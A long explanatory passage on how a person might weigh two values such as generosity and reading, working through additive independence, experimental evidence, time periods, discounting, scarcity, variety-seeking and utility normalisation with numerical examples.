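Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made the difference between the two gambles precise in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Values are additively independent if a person's ranking of gambles depends only on how likely each score is for each value, and not on which scores occur together. For someone who follows expected utility, this condition holds exactly when her utility is a sum with one term for each value.

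This requirement is stronger than separability. Separability is about sure options, and with Debreu's other conditions it implies that a sum ranks them correctly. A person who follows expected utility may average some increasing function of that sum. If the function is a straight line, she is indifferent between the two gambles. If its slope rises, she prefers "both or neither", and if its slope falls, she prefers "one or the other". The exponential soft minimum applies a function with a rising slope to the sum of −w·exp(−βu).

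Keeney and Raiffa also discuss a weaker condition, utility independence, under which a person's attitude to gambles on reading doesn't depend on the level at which her generosity is fixed. For two values it allows a utility of the form

G + R + k·G·R

where G and R are the separate utilities of generosity and reading, and k is a constant. When k is zero, this is a sum. A positive k favours "both or neither" and a negative k favours "one or the other".

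### What people choose

Researchers have tested these preferences since the 1960s. *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences* (von Winterfeldt, 1976) reviews early experiments, including von Winterfeldt's own from 1971 on flats that differed in their distance from campus and their transport links. A sum described people's preferences among the flats, but when they chose between gambles for the same flats, they systematically violated additive independence. So we can infer little about people's preferences among gambles from an additive ranking of sure things.

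The sum still predicted most of their preferences well. Von Winterfeldt warns that this is weak evidence for adding, because a sum can closely approximate many other rules when people prefer more of everything and their answers contain some error.

His 1976 experiment used petrol and minced beef. One gamble might give an even chance of both 16 gallons of petrol and 10 pounds of beef or nothing, while the other would give an even chance of the petrol alone or the beef alone. People tended to prefer the second, whether they stated a preference, gave a rating or named a cash value. They also tended to favour whichever gamble they had earlier matched to a standard, a bias that none of the models explains.

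*Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) gives more detail, taken from the version von Winterfeldt published in 1980. The study had 18 subjects and 36 bundles of petrol and beef, and all but two subjects clearly showed the preference. Apparently only the cash valuations could lead to real prizes.

Andersen and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with money at two dates. In 2009 they recruited 413 people to represent Denmark's adult population. Each person made 40 choices between two kinds of gamble. One always paid a large amount at one date and a small amount at the other. The other paid either two large amounts or two small ones. Depending on the group, the amounts ranged from 50 to 4,500 kroner, and the dates were between two weeks and a year apart. The chance of the better outcome rose in steps from 10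 to 100 per cent. At 50 per cent, the choice had the same form as "one or the other" against "both or neither".

Other tasks measured the subjects' impatience and their caution about money paid on a single date, either of which could affect the main choices. The researchers then estimated a parameter, η (eta), which is zero if people add the utilities of the two payments and positive if they prefer the mixed gamble. They estimated η at 0.32, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.40.

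The effect was large in money terms. For payments of 3,850 or 100 kroner at even odds, the researchers estimated that people would give up 1,522 kroner of the expected payment to avoid the risk in the "both or neither" gamble. Of this, 612 kroner came from a dislike of having the same luck, good or bad, at both dates, which economists call correlation aversion. The estimate of η stayed positive when the researchers used other models of impatience, and rose to 0.47 when they allowed people to misweight probabilities.

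Taken at face value, these results count against both rules, since a sum implies indifference and averaging soft minimums implies the opposite preference. But money at two dates is a poor stand-in for two values. Somebody who receives 3,850 kroner in March can save some of it for June, so she may care mostly about the total. The mixed gamble guarantees one large payment and one small one, which removes nearly all the risk from that total. A person can't turn generosity into reading in the same way. Petrol and beef are somewhat better stand-ins, although someone who wins petrol can spend the money she saves on beef.

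Jobs are a closer comparison. In *Risk Preferences for Gains and Losses in Multiple Objective Decision Making*, Fischer, Kamlet and colleagues compared gambles on cash flows over several periods with gambles on jobs that changed both salary and type of work. With cash flows, people preferred mixed outcomes for gains and were neutral for losses. With jobs, they preferred mixed outcomes for both, and more strongly for losses. People's choices about cash flows would therefore have been a misleading guide to how they felt about a worse job with lower pay.

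Other results for losses are less consistent. Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1984) studied 128 managers in *Multiattribute Risky Choice Behavior*. Fischer and colleagues report that the managers preferred mixed outcomes for gains but the opposite for losses. Andersen and colleagues also cite a study by Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein of hypothetical choices about years of life and health, which supported neutrality.

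There is also some evidence about values for the world. Andersen and colleagues describe a study by Gangadharan, Harrison and Leroux in which donors chose between aid projects with uncertain effects on water supply and sanitation. Private donors preferred gambles in which success with one could make up for failure with the other, whereas aid agencies tend to promote projects in which the two improve together.

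The evidence gives little support to averaging soft minimums as a description of how people choose. It is weaker evidence about balance itself, because the prizes added to lives that already contained many other things. A subject who won petrol and no beef could still eat, whereas Armstrong was worried about never reading again. The experiments also don't affect the choice facing the person with ten free hours, because it involves no coin toss. She can divide her week the same way whether she calls her rule a soft minimum or a sum with diminishing returns.

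## Over what period each value must be served

A person with ten free hours a week doesn't have to split them evenly every week. She could spend all ten being generous one week and all ten reading the next. Over the fortnight she would score 10 on each value, the same as if she had spent five hours on each every week. Whether the two plans are equally good depends on whether she applies her rule to the fortnight or to each week.

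### Totals or weekly scores

The table scores both plans with weights of 0.6 for generosity and 0.4 for reading, and a sharpness of 1.

| Way of scoring the fortnight | Alternating weeks | Five hours of each every week |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 | 10 |
| Soft minimum of the two totals | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of the weekly soft minimums | 1.4 | 10 |

A weighted sum gives both plans the same score, because the order of adding makes no difference. It ranks both below two weeks of only generosity, which scores 12. A soft minimum of the totals also scores the two plans equally. The sum of weekly soft minimums gives the alternating plan a lower score, because each week leaves one value at zero.

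The choice resembles the one between averaging before and after a coin toss, but using totals is easier to defend here because someone who alternates weeks actually gets both values.

The period also affects how she divides her time when every week is the same. At sharpness 0.1, the exponential soft minimum gives generosity about four hours more than reading, however much time she has. That is a large difference in a week but a small one in a year. If she applies the formula to a year's totals, she spends 262 hours on generosity and 258 on reading. She can avoid this by applying the formula to her average week. The product rule doesn't have this problem because it divides her time in the same proportions over any period.

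### A week, a year or a life

Armstrong didn't say how long his "longer periods" should be. A sensible length depends partly on how much harm a gap does. Nobody can sleep for four months and then stay awake for eight, so sleep needs a period of about a day. A friendship may survive a month without contact, but not a decade. People can probably go longer still without reading, though someone who stops for years may lose the habit.

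Longer periods let her take advantage of changing circumstances. Suppose a local charity is busy every other week. In the busy weeks, an hour of generosity yields 2 points and an hour of reading only half a point, and in the quiet weeks the figures reverse. If she maximises a soft minimum each week, with equal weights and a sharpness of 1, she spends about 7.4 hours on whichever activity yields less that week and ends the fortnight with 8.8 points of each. If she maximises it over the whole fortnight instead, she spends each week on the activity that yields more and gets 20 points of each.

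Judging by a whole life gives her the most freedom, and it suits the view that balance is a feature of a life. But she could then put off reading for forty years, still intending to catch up, and die or lose her sight first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes situations that lead people into a series of decisions that serves their large, ongoing concerns very badly. Reading could go this way because any one evening without a book makes almost no difference to a lifetime of reading.

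If she applies her rule to each calendar year, she could still go twelve months without being generous. She could be generous from January to June, read from July through the following June, and then be generous for the rest of that year. Both calendar years would be balanced. To prevent such gaps, she has to apply her rule to every stretch of twelve months, whatever month it starts in.

### Keeping a running total

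To follow a rule about totals, she has to remember what she did on earlier evenings. If the options are the same every evening and she ignores the past, she has no reason to choose differently on Tuesday than she did on Monday. She could choose at random, with a 30 per cent chance of reading each evening, but then she would have about a 3 per cent chance of going ten evenings without reading.

If she remembers her totals so far, she can choose whatever adds most to the soft minimum. Suppose she has ten evenings, and each one adds a point to whichever value she spends it on. At sharpness 0.1, an evening of generosity raises the soft minimum by an amount proportional to 0.6·exp(−0.1G), and an evening of reading by an amount proportional to 0.4·exp(−0.1R), where G and R are her generosity and reading totals. The table compares these amounts.

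| Evening | Totals so far (generosity, reading) | Gain from generosity | Gain from reading | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | Generosity |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.543 | 0.400 | Generosity |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 0.491 | 0.400 | Generosity |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 0.444 | 0.400 | Generosity |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 0.402 | 0.400 | Generosity |
| 6 | 5, 0 | 0.364 | 0.400 | Reading |
| 7 | 5, 1 | 0.364 | 0.362 | Generosity |
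| 8 | 6, 1 | 0.329 | 0.362 | Reading |
| 9 | 6, 2 | 0.329 | 0.327 | Generosity |
| 10 | 7, 2 | 0.298 | 0.327 | Reading |

She ends with seven evenings of generosity and three of reading, the same split as in the ten-hour week. At sharpness 1 she would alternate from the start and finish with five of each. Under a weighted sum, the gains stay at 0.6 and 0.4 every evening, so she never reads.

She only has to remember the two totals, not what she did each evening. The rule also works when her plans are interrupted. If a sick neighbour takes up four evenings she had meant for reading, her generosity total rises and she reads more afterwards. But the rule doesn't account for future opportunities, so she won't save her reading for a holiday when she could read a novel a day.

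Counting hours from long ago can also cause trouble. Suppose she spent ten years as a student reading for 20 hours a week and doing nothing generous, and now has ten free hours a week. A soft minimum applied to lifetime totals would have her spend about 20 years on generosity alone before she opened another book. Few people who want to keep reading would give it up for that long because they read so much when they were young.

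A running average solves this by giving older weeks less weight. Each week she could take 90 per cent of her old average for each value and add 10 per cent of the new week's score. The former student would then be ready to read again after about ten weeks. She still has to choose a period, because the rate at which older weeks lose weight determines how long a value can go without attention, but the period no longer has a sharp beginning or end.

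### Sharing a mobile network

Engineers have used a rule of this kind for years to share a mobile network's capacity. A base station sends data in very short time slots, often to one phone at a time, and the speed each phone can receive changes from moment to moment. Under proportional-fair scheduling, the station serves the phone with the highest ratio of the speed it can receive now to the running average of what it has actually received. The station then updates every phone's average.

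Suppose one phone is near the mast and another is far away. In half the slots, the near phone can receive 12 units of data and the far phone 1. In the other half, the near phone can receive 8 and the far phone 3. The table gives the average each phone receives per slot.

| Rule | Near phone | Far phone |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 10 | 0 |
| Taking turns, whatever the conditions | 5 | 1 |
| Proportional-fair | 6 | 1.5 |
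| Highest strict minimum | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The proportional-fair station serves each phone when its signal is good for that phone. With averages of 6 and 1.5, the near phone's ratio is 2 in its better slots, while the far phone's is only 0.67. In the other slots, the far phone's ratio is 2 and the near phone's is 1.33. Both phones get more data than they would by taking turns. The strict minimum would give the far phone a little more, but cut the near phone's data by more than two-thirds.

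This is the product rule in its logarithmic form. A small increase in an average raises its logarithm by the increase divided by the average, so serving the phone with the highest ratio adds the most to the sum of the logarithms. If the running averages cover many slots, choosing this way in each slot brings the product of the long-run averages close to its maximum.

A person could use the same method by comparing how good tonight would be for reading with how much she has read lately. A new novel by a favourite author might then justify spending the evening reading instead of volunteering.

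The right period depends on what the service is for. Someone watching a film won't notice a two-second gap in the data if the phone has already stored the next ten seconds, but someone on a call will. Evening out the data over a minute would be fine for the film, but a minute is too long a period for the call.

### Values discounted at different rates

Over decades, how quickly a person discounts each value also matters. A discount factor of 0.95 means a point of generosity next year counts for 95 per cent as much as a point this year. Suppose she uses 0.95 for generosity, because people need help now, and 0.99 for reading, because what she learns stays with her. After fifty years, the weight on reading relative to generosity has grown by a factor of (0.99/0.95)^50, or about 7.9.

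With starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and ten hours a week, maximizing a weighted sum over fifty years means she spends the first ten years on generosity and the remaining forty on reading. The switch happens because she discounts reading more slowly.

But she may never carry out this plan. If she restarts the calculation each year with the original weights, generosity always comes out ahead for the current year, and she again plans to read in ten years' time.

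*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which this is clearly a mistake. Each day, an agent can either play, which is worth 0.5 and has a daily discount factor of 0.5, or work, which is worth 0.3 and has a daily discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00 in total, and working forever is worth 3.00. Playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, the highest of all, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The calculation is the same every day, so the agent ends up playing forever, which is the worst of these plans.

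In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011, journal version 2015), Jackson and Yariv show that the problem isn't limited to procrastinators. In their example, a couple, Constantine and Patience, add their utilities together. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. Together they prefer 10 units today (total utility 20) to 15 tomorrow (19.5). If both rewards come a day later, they prefer the 15 (13.35) to the 10 (13). The further ahead they look, the more closely their joint choices follow Patience's discount factor.

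Their theorem applies not only to sums but to any smooth method of combining utilities that respects unanimous preferences and keeps the same rankings when everything happens a day later. If the members discount at different rates, such a method must follow only one member's preferences. An exponential soft minimum of the members' discounted totals is smooth, respects unanimity and depends on every member, so delaying everything by a day can change its rankings.

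Jackson and Yariv say the members could be different motives within one person. But their theorem is about a single stream of consumption that all members share, and an hour she spends reading is an hour she can't spend on generosity. They describe a similar result by Stéphane Zuber for members with separate streams, which is closer to her case.

They also ran laboratory experiments in which people made choices for others whose discount factors differed. Three-quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than two per cent were consistent over time. Just under a third chose as if they were only adding up payoffs, and the rest also gave some weight to inequality. So people who care about equality run into the same difficulty.

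The theorem requires more than sticking to a plan. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, which means that the best plan at one date is still the best at later dates, from time invariance, which means that preferences stay the same when the whole schedule moves to an earlier or later date. Constantine and Patience can be time consistent if they give up time invariance. If they lower their weights to 0.5 and 0.8 on the second day, instead of starting again at 1 and 1, they will still prefer to wait for the 15.

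Pitis reaches the same solution in general form. If each value can have any discount factor, no method without memory can follow expected utility, stick to its plans and be indifferent between options that are equal on every value. The solution is to multiply each value's weight by its discount factor after every step. In the work and play example, the weights after one day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work is then worth 2.70 and playing another day before working is worth 2.68, so the agent works. The agent only has to remember one number per value, as with the running totals.

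The drawback is that the first day's preferences decide everything afterwards. A woman of seventy would have to live by the weights she chose at twenty, adjusted only for discounting. Pitis thinks this is a strong reason not to insist on perfect consistency over a long period, and suggests two compromises. The agent could reset its weights at regular intervals, though the procrastinator would then play after each reset. Or it could blend the old weights with the current ones at each step, so earlier preferences fade gradually.

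In a test of blending, the agent's preferences changed over ten steps until it valued an occasional day of play. With no weight on the past, it played for the first five days and then every tenth day, which was worth 2.635 by the standards of the first day. With 98 per cent of the weight on the past, it played once, worked for 50 days and then played every tenth day. That was worth 3.198, almost as much as the 3.200 from following the original plan forever. This is encouraging, but it is only one small example.

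Even the product rule doesn't guarantee some of each value every year. Suppose the person with ten free hours adds up her discounted scores for each value over fifty years and maximises the weighted product of the two totals. Her best plan is about 21 years of generosity followed by 29 years of reading. The product rule ensures that she gets some of both over the fifty years, but generosity comes first because she discounts it faster than reading.

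She might prefer to spend six hours a week on generosity and four on reading throughout. Averaged over each year, this scores 111 for generosity and 158 for reading, while the plan with two long blocks scores 132 and 205, so the steady plan is worse by both of her measures. If she still prefers it, she has to say that the discounted totals leave something out, such as the good of being generous and well read at the same time. She could also decide that the two discount factors should be the same, which would remove the reason for two long blocks.

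### Weights that follow predictions

A system that remembers the past doesn't always favour whoever has received less. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes Alice and Bob, who share a robot but disagree about what it will observe. They want it to divide a cake, and each values a whole cake at 30 units, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

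Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. A robot that keeps fixed weights on their expected utilities can't carry it out, because it would either split the cake whatever the colour or favour the same person each time.

Critch proves that a policy on the frontier must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's and she gets the whole cake. When people have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

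A running-total rule would then favour Bob, who has had no cake, but Critch's rule favours Alice. Suppose a second cake arrives, Alice and Bob disagree about its colour in the same way, and it looks green. The weights become equal again and the robot splits the cake, leaving Alice with one and a half cakes and Bob with half of one. Bob agreed to these terms because he expected to do well from them.

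It's hard to see why one person should treat her own values like this. She relies on the same beliefs about the world when she pursues generosity and reading, so any mistake in those beliefs affects both.

### When one good becomes scarce

The exchange rate between two values can also change over the years because one becomes much easier to serve. *An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008) considers ordinary consumption, which keeps growing, and environmental goods such as clean water and biodiversity, which don't.

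Sterner and Persson were responding to the *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change. Critics said its case for large cuts in emissions relied on a very low discount rate. Sterner and Persson argued that large cuts could be justified even with a high rate. Most models assumed that a dollar's worth of extra consumption could always make up for a dollar's worth of environmental damage, as a weighted sum does. If people in the future have plenty of gadgets but too little clean water, more gadgets may be a poor replacement for the water.

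Agriculture, for example, makes up about 24 per cent of the world economy, so losing 1 per cent of the harvest might cost 0.24 per cent of total output. But losing half the harvest would cost far more than 12 per cent, because people would pay almost anything for the food that was left.

Sterner and Persson combined the two goods with a formula from the family that includes the weighted sum, the product rule and the strict minimum. They gave environmental goods 10 per cent of today's total value and set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5. At that elasticity, if environmental goods rose 1 per cent in price relative to other goods, people would buy 0.5 per cent less of them relative to other goods. The elasticity is one divided by inequality aversion, so 0.5 corresponds to an inequality aversion of 2.

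The *Stern Review* projected that consumption per person would rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, a factor of about 12.4. The table shows what this would mean under the formula if environmental goods stayed at today's level.

| Inequality aversion | Value of one more unit of environmental goods, measured in ordinary goods | Environmental goods as a share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | Same as today | 0.9% |
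| 0.5 | 3.5 times today's | 3% |
| 1 (product rule) | 12 times today's | 10% |
| 2 (Sterner and Persson) | 153 times today's | 58% |

If society can move resources between ordinary consumption and the environment, a weighted sum favours whichever adds more per unit of effort, which will increasingly be consumption. Under the product rule, society keeps spending 10 per cent on the environment. With an inequality aversion above 1, it moves more and more spending to the environment because the environment has fallen behind. The ten-hour week showed the same pattern when generosity became more productive.

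An exponential soft minimum reacts much more strongly. If both goods start at one point and the sharpness is 1, the exchange rate rises by a factor of more than 80,000. A lower sharpness makes the rise less extreme, but a rule based on differences is a poor fit for a good that grows by a percentage each year.

In Sterner and Persson's version of a standard climate model, the best policy under a high discount rate alone led to more than 600 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide by the end of the century. Adding limited substitution at the same discount rate reduced this to about 450, close to the result with the *Stern Review*'s discount rate. When they raised the elasticity of substitution to 1, which gives the product rule, almost all of this effect disappeared.

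The rule for combining goods can therefore matter as much as the discount rate, but nobody knows the right elasticity. Sterner and Persson admit that it is hard to estimate and would differ between environmental goods. They expect the goods that are hardest to replace to dominate, because their share of total value grows.

Scarcity can also look like a difference in patience. If consumption grows by 1.3 per cent a year and inequality aversion is 2, an environmental good whose supply stays constant becomes about 2.6 per cent more valuable each year relative to ordinary goods. Someone who discounts ordinary goods at 5 per cent would then seem to discount the environmental good at about 2.4 per cent. So before using separate discount factors for generosity and reading, a person should check whether she cares less about one of them in the future or just expects to have plenty of it.

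### Wanting variety by mistake

All these methods assume that the person's wish for some of each is sound. Experiments with snacks suggest that people sometimes plan more variety than they end up wanting.

In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (Simonson, 1990), people chose three snacks to eat on three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64 per cent picked three different snacks, compared with only 9 per cent of those who chose each snack on the day. Simonson and Winer (1992), in *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, found from purchase records that when shoppers bought more yogurt at once, they were more likely to include flavours they didn't usually buy, though they were also more likely to choose their regular brand.

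The simplest explanation is that people get tired of things. Read and Loewenstein (1995) point out in *Diversification Bias* that this should matter less when there is more time between snacks. A second orange right after the first may be unappealing, but an orange tomorrow is probably as good as the one today. They describe this with a formula from the same family as the product rule. In this report's terms, inequality aversion falls towards zero as the gap between snacks grows. Once the gap is long enough, the formula becomes a weighted sum, and the best plan is to have the favourite every time.

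People may also choose variety for sensible reasons. They may not know which snack they will like, or they may want to learn about the alternatives. Those who choose day by day may also want variety but forget what they had before. Read and Loewenstein tested these explanations and found support for none of them. They let some people taste the snacks before choosing, promised others a taste afterwards, and reminded those who chose day by day of their earlier choices.

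They concluded that two mistakes were largely responsible. People treat a week between snacks as if it were a few minutes, so they expect to be more tired of their favourite than they will be. They also treat choices made together as a package, which seems to call for variety. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell, people who ate yogurt every day for a week expected to like it much less by the end, but they liked it more on the seventh day than on the first.

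Later work has mostly agreed. *Is variety the spice of life?* reports that studies, including one from 2001 by Read and three colleagues, have consistently found that people predict a stronger preference for variety than they show when choosing in the moment.

How people choose can also affect how much variety they end up with. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* compares building a bouquet one flower at a time with picking one ready-made, and suggests that the difference is partly combinatorial, because there are more ways to make a mixed bundle than a uniform one. Someone choosing three snacks at random from six kinds would get three different ones 56 per cent of the time, so a figure like 64 per cent is not by itself a sign of a strong taste for variety. The 9 per cent is more striking, because it shows how often people go back to something they like.

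Simonson's participants also had to decide in advance what to eat on each day. But a shopper who buys several different snacks can still choose among them each day, so buying a mixture may be reasonable.

A person planning her year could easily make the same mistakes. In January she might give half her evenings to reading because an even split looks right on the calendar, then find in March that she would gladly have volunteered on most of them. If the thought of so much volunteering put her off only because she pictured it all at once, she should trust her experience over the plan.

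But someone who chooses evening by evening, and picks generosity each time because it seems a little more worthwhile, may go years without reading a book. Having the same snack three days running loses very little by comparison, even if another would have been slightly better. Getting tired of an activity is a reason for variety within a day or a week, but that reason weakens as the time between repetitions increases. Armstrong's worry about never reading again grows with the time spent not reading, so a mistaken forecast of boredom can't explain it.

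## How zero points, scales and weights are set

So far, the person with ten free hours has scored one point for each hour she spends on a value and zero for no hours. She could just as well count reading in chapters, or include the reading she does on the way to work. She would be scoring the same life either way, but her rule might lead her to plan a very different week.

### What each rule needs to know

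A weighted sum's ranking of plans depends on the size of a point but not on where zero is set. With weights of 0.6 for generosity and 0.4 for reading, she spends all ten hours on generosity. If she starts scoring reading in half-hours but keeps the weights, an hour of reading adds 0.8 instead of 0.4, so she spends all ten hours reading. If she instead adds five points to every plan's reading score, every total rises by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

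Both changes affect the exponential soft minimum. Adding c points to every generosity score multiplies the penalty exp(−βg) by exp(−βc), which has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying generosity's weight by exp(−βc). At sharpness 1, two extra points cut the weight to about a seventh. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling the sharpness. At sharpness 0.1, she spends 7.0 hours on generosity if she counts both values in hours, but 6.0 if she counts them in half-hours. So she can't interpret a sharpness of 0.1 until she has decided how much a point represents.

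The product rule ignores units, as Nash's condition requires, but its zero matters a great deal.

| Rule | Moving one value's zero | Changing one value's unit | Changing all units by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect | Changes its weight | No effect |
| Exponential soft minimum | Changes its weight | Gives it a sharpness of its own | Changes the overall sharpness |
| Product rule | Can reverse the ranking | No effect | No effect |
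| Strict minimum | Can reverse the ranking | Can reverse the ranking | No effect |

Suppose she also reads on the train for five hours a week, half an hour each way on five days. She gives the two values equal weights and compares two plans for her free time.

| Plan for the ten free hours | Product, counting free time only | Product, counting the train too |
|---|---|---|
| 8 generosity, 2 reading | 8 × 2 = 16 | 8 × 7 = 56 |
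| 4 generosity, 6 reading | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 × 11 = 44 |

The second plan ranks higher if she leaves out the train and lower if she counts it. A soft minimum at sharpness 1 reverses the ranking in the same way, while a weighted sum scores the plans equally in both cases.

Counting her reading on the train seems right if she is worried about never reading again, but wrong if she cares about long novels that she can't follow on a crowded train. Zero is harder to set for other values, because nobody knows what zero friendship would be, and a product makes little sense for scores below zero. In Nash's bargaining problem, zero was what each person would get without a deal, but generosity and reading have no such fallback.

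### The best and worst achievable results

Normalisation is a rule for putting different value scores on a common scale before combining them. On Armstrong's scale, which runs from 0 for the worst achievable result to 1 for the best, the score for any result is

(result − worst) / (best − worst)

If an hour of generosity yields nine points, ten hours yield 90, and dividing by 90 makes each hour worth 0.1. An hour of reading is also worth 0.1, so the original zeros and units no longer affect the result. Unfortunately, the division also removes the effect of her having become nine times better at helping people.

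*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the gap between best and worst as a price. Suppose a nemesis who wants the opposite of what a value favours is about to take over the person's decisions. The gap is the most that an agent who cared only about that value would pay to take control instead. Dividing by this gap gives every value the same stake in who decides.

When scores are divided by the range between the worst and best possible results, the worst result can change what someone chooses even if nobody would choose that result. Suppose a woman has ten hours to split between generosity and reading, each hour scores one point, and the weights are 0.4 for generosity and 0.6 for reading. With a range of 10 points for each, an hour of reading adds 0.06 to her total and an hour of generosity adds 0.04, so she reads for all ten hours. Then somebody offers to take away her books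 and leave her so sick of reading that she would score −10 on it. She doesn't intend to accept, but the offer doubles the range for reading to 20 points. An hour of reading now adds only 0.03, so she spends all ten hours on generosity instead.

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five ways of setting the scale. Under all five, an unchosen option can change the choice, and misreporting a value's scores can sometimes lead to a better result for that value. Armstrong is also uneasy about giving the worst result such a large role, because it seems to invite extortion.

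He found it more natural to measure the distance from the average result to the best, because an agent tries to move from the first to the second. In his example, there are a hundred people, and one preference gains two points for each person who smiles. Another loses two points for each smile beyond 94, because that many would be creepy. If every number of smiles from 0 to 100 counts equally, the best result is 100 points above average for the first preference and 0.42 points above average for the second. After normalising this way, the second preference needs only 0.4 per cent of the first one's weight to keep the number of smiles at 94. With the best-to-worst method, it would need 6 per cent.

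Armstrong thinks it is reasonable for a preference that objects to only a few results to have this much influence over them. But in this example, the choice of method changes the required weight by a factor of more than 14.

### Equal variance

Variance measures how widely a set of scores spreads around its average. It is the mean of the squared distances from that average. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and dividing each value's scores by their standard deviation gives every value the same variance.

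The main defence of this method is *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by the philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. They mostly discuss people and moral theories, but suggest in a footnote that the method might also work for goods such as wellbeing and the environment. They try to define an equal say for each party in two ways. Equalising variance follows from reasonable assumptions under both definitions, but equalising the range does so under only one, so they tentatively prefer variance.

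MacAskill and colleagues also warn against setting a new scale for each decision. Suppose generosity, reading and friendship have equal weights. Three plans rank A, B, C on generosity, B, C, A on reading, and C, A, B on friendship. When only two plans are available, normalising makes the gap between them equally large on every value, so the plan that is better on two of the three values wins. The person then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every method of this type can produce such cycles. They would set the scale once, using all the decisions a person might face and how likely each one was before she knew anything about her situation. This prevents the cycles, but hardly anybody could work out those probabilities.

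Another problem with variance is that it depends on how many similar options there are. Suppose the person has a free Saturday and gives generosity a weight of 0.54 and reading a weight of 0.46. She can volunteer (10 points of generosity), read a novel (10 points of reading) or read a magazine (5 points of reading).

| Options | Normalised total for volunteering | Normalised total for the novel |
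|---|---|---|
| Volunteering, the novel and one magazine | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| The same, plus a second magazine just as good as the first | 1.25 | 1.30 |

She volunteers if the shop has one magazine and reads the novel if it has two. The extra magazine makes no difference under the best-to-worst method. She could also fix the problem by counting the two magazines as one option, but she would then have to decide which options count as the same.

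Armstrong's biggest worry about variance is that irrelevant information can affect it. Suppose a person's choices affect generosity only on dry days and reading only on rainy days, and half of all days are rainy. She then starts to distinguish rainy days with even dates from rainy days with odd dates. A plan picked at random may now be good for reading on one kind of rainy day and bad for it on the other, and these effects partly cancel out. The variance for reading halves, and its normalised weight rises by 41 per cent, although dates have nothing to do with reading. The real world has countless other irrelevant distinctions, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal.

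Armstrong calls the best-to-worst method the dumbest of the five, but he came to respect it partly because it handles both duplicate options and irrelevant distinctions correctly.

### The agent's power and the date

After Armstrong used the best-to-worst method in his population ethics example, a commenter asked whose best and worst he meant. For somebody who wants as much happiness as possible, controlling the whole universe would be about eight billion times better than controlling one person's share of it. For a value with strongly diminishing returns, it might be only two or a hundred times better. The relative weights of the two values therefore depend on how much power we assume when calculating them.

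Armstrong first replied that either assumption would work, then corrected himself and said that the agent should estimate the best and worst it could realistically achieve. The commenter objected that two people who differed only in ability would then have different values.

A small calculation supports the objection. Suppose two people weight poverty and reading equally. Their poverty scores rise in proportion to the resources they control, and their reading scores rise with the square root of those resources. The first person controls 1 unit, so both ranges are 1. The second controls 100 units, so the ranges are 100 for poverty and 10 for reading. After normalising, a point on poverty is worth one point on reading to the first person but a tenth of a point to the second.

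Armstrong answered that the range is supposed to include the person's full impact. It measures how much a value gains if the person works for it rather than against it, and that difference is huge if she is about to program a powerful AI system. This explains what the number means, but other readers and I would find it strange if a promotion at work changed how many books a person would give up to relieve the same amount of poverty.

 

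The weights also depend on when the agent normalises. Armstrong accepted that the method is "completely time-inconsistent" and said the agent should therefore normalise once and never again. The commenter thought this was a bad sign, because people would almost certainly regret the weights they had fixed.

Armstrong replied that the same is true of any method based on differences in future results. Suppose one value will end up at either 0 or 1 by tomorrow, and nothing after that can change it by more than a ten-billionth. Another will reach 1 only if the person does the same thing every day for ten years. If she normalises today, both have a range of about 1. If she waits two days, the first value's range is tiny, and dividing by it makes any remaining changes in that value count billions of times more. Normalising from an ideal moment in the past would still require her to choose that moment.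 He added that this isn't regret in the usual sense, because the person is comparing weights on preferences that are all her own.

He is probably right that every such method depends on the date, but that could equally be a reason to avoid them all. The commenter preferred to keep options open until people understand their values better, and to use normalisation only as a second best when they have to choose quickly.

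*Best utility normalisation method to date?* proposes a different baseline. Each value's baseline is its average score when one value is picked at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and the best plan by that value is chosen. Its scale is the distance from this baseline to its best possible score. Plans that aren't best by any value don't affect the scale, and neither do duplicate options.

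However, it favours values that already have more weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the ten-hour week, the baseline is 6 points of generosity and 4 of reading, which are 4 and 6 points short of the best. Dividing by these distances and then applying the weights makes a point of generosity worth 2.25 points of reading, instead of 1.5. Armstrong noticed this double counting and wasn't sure how serious it was.

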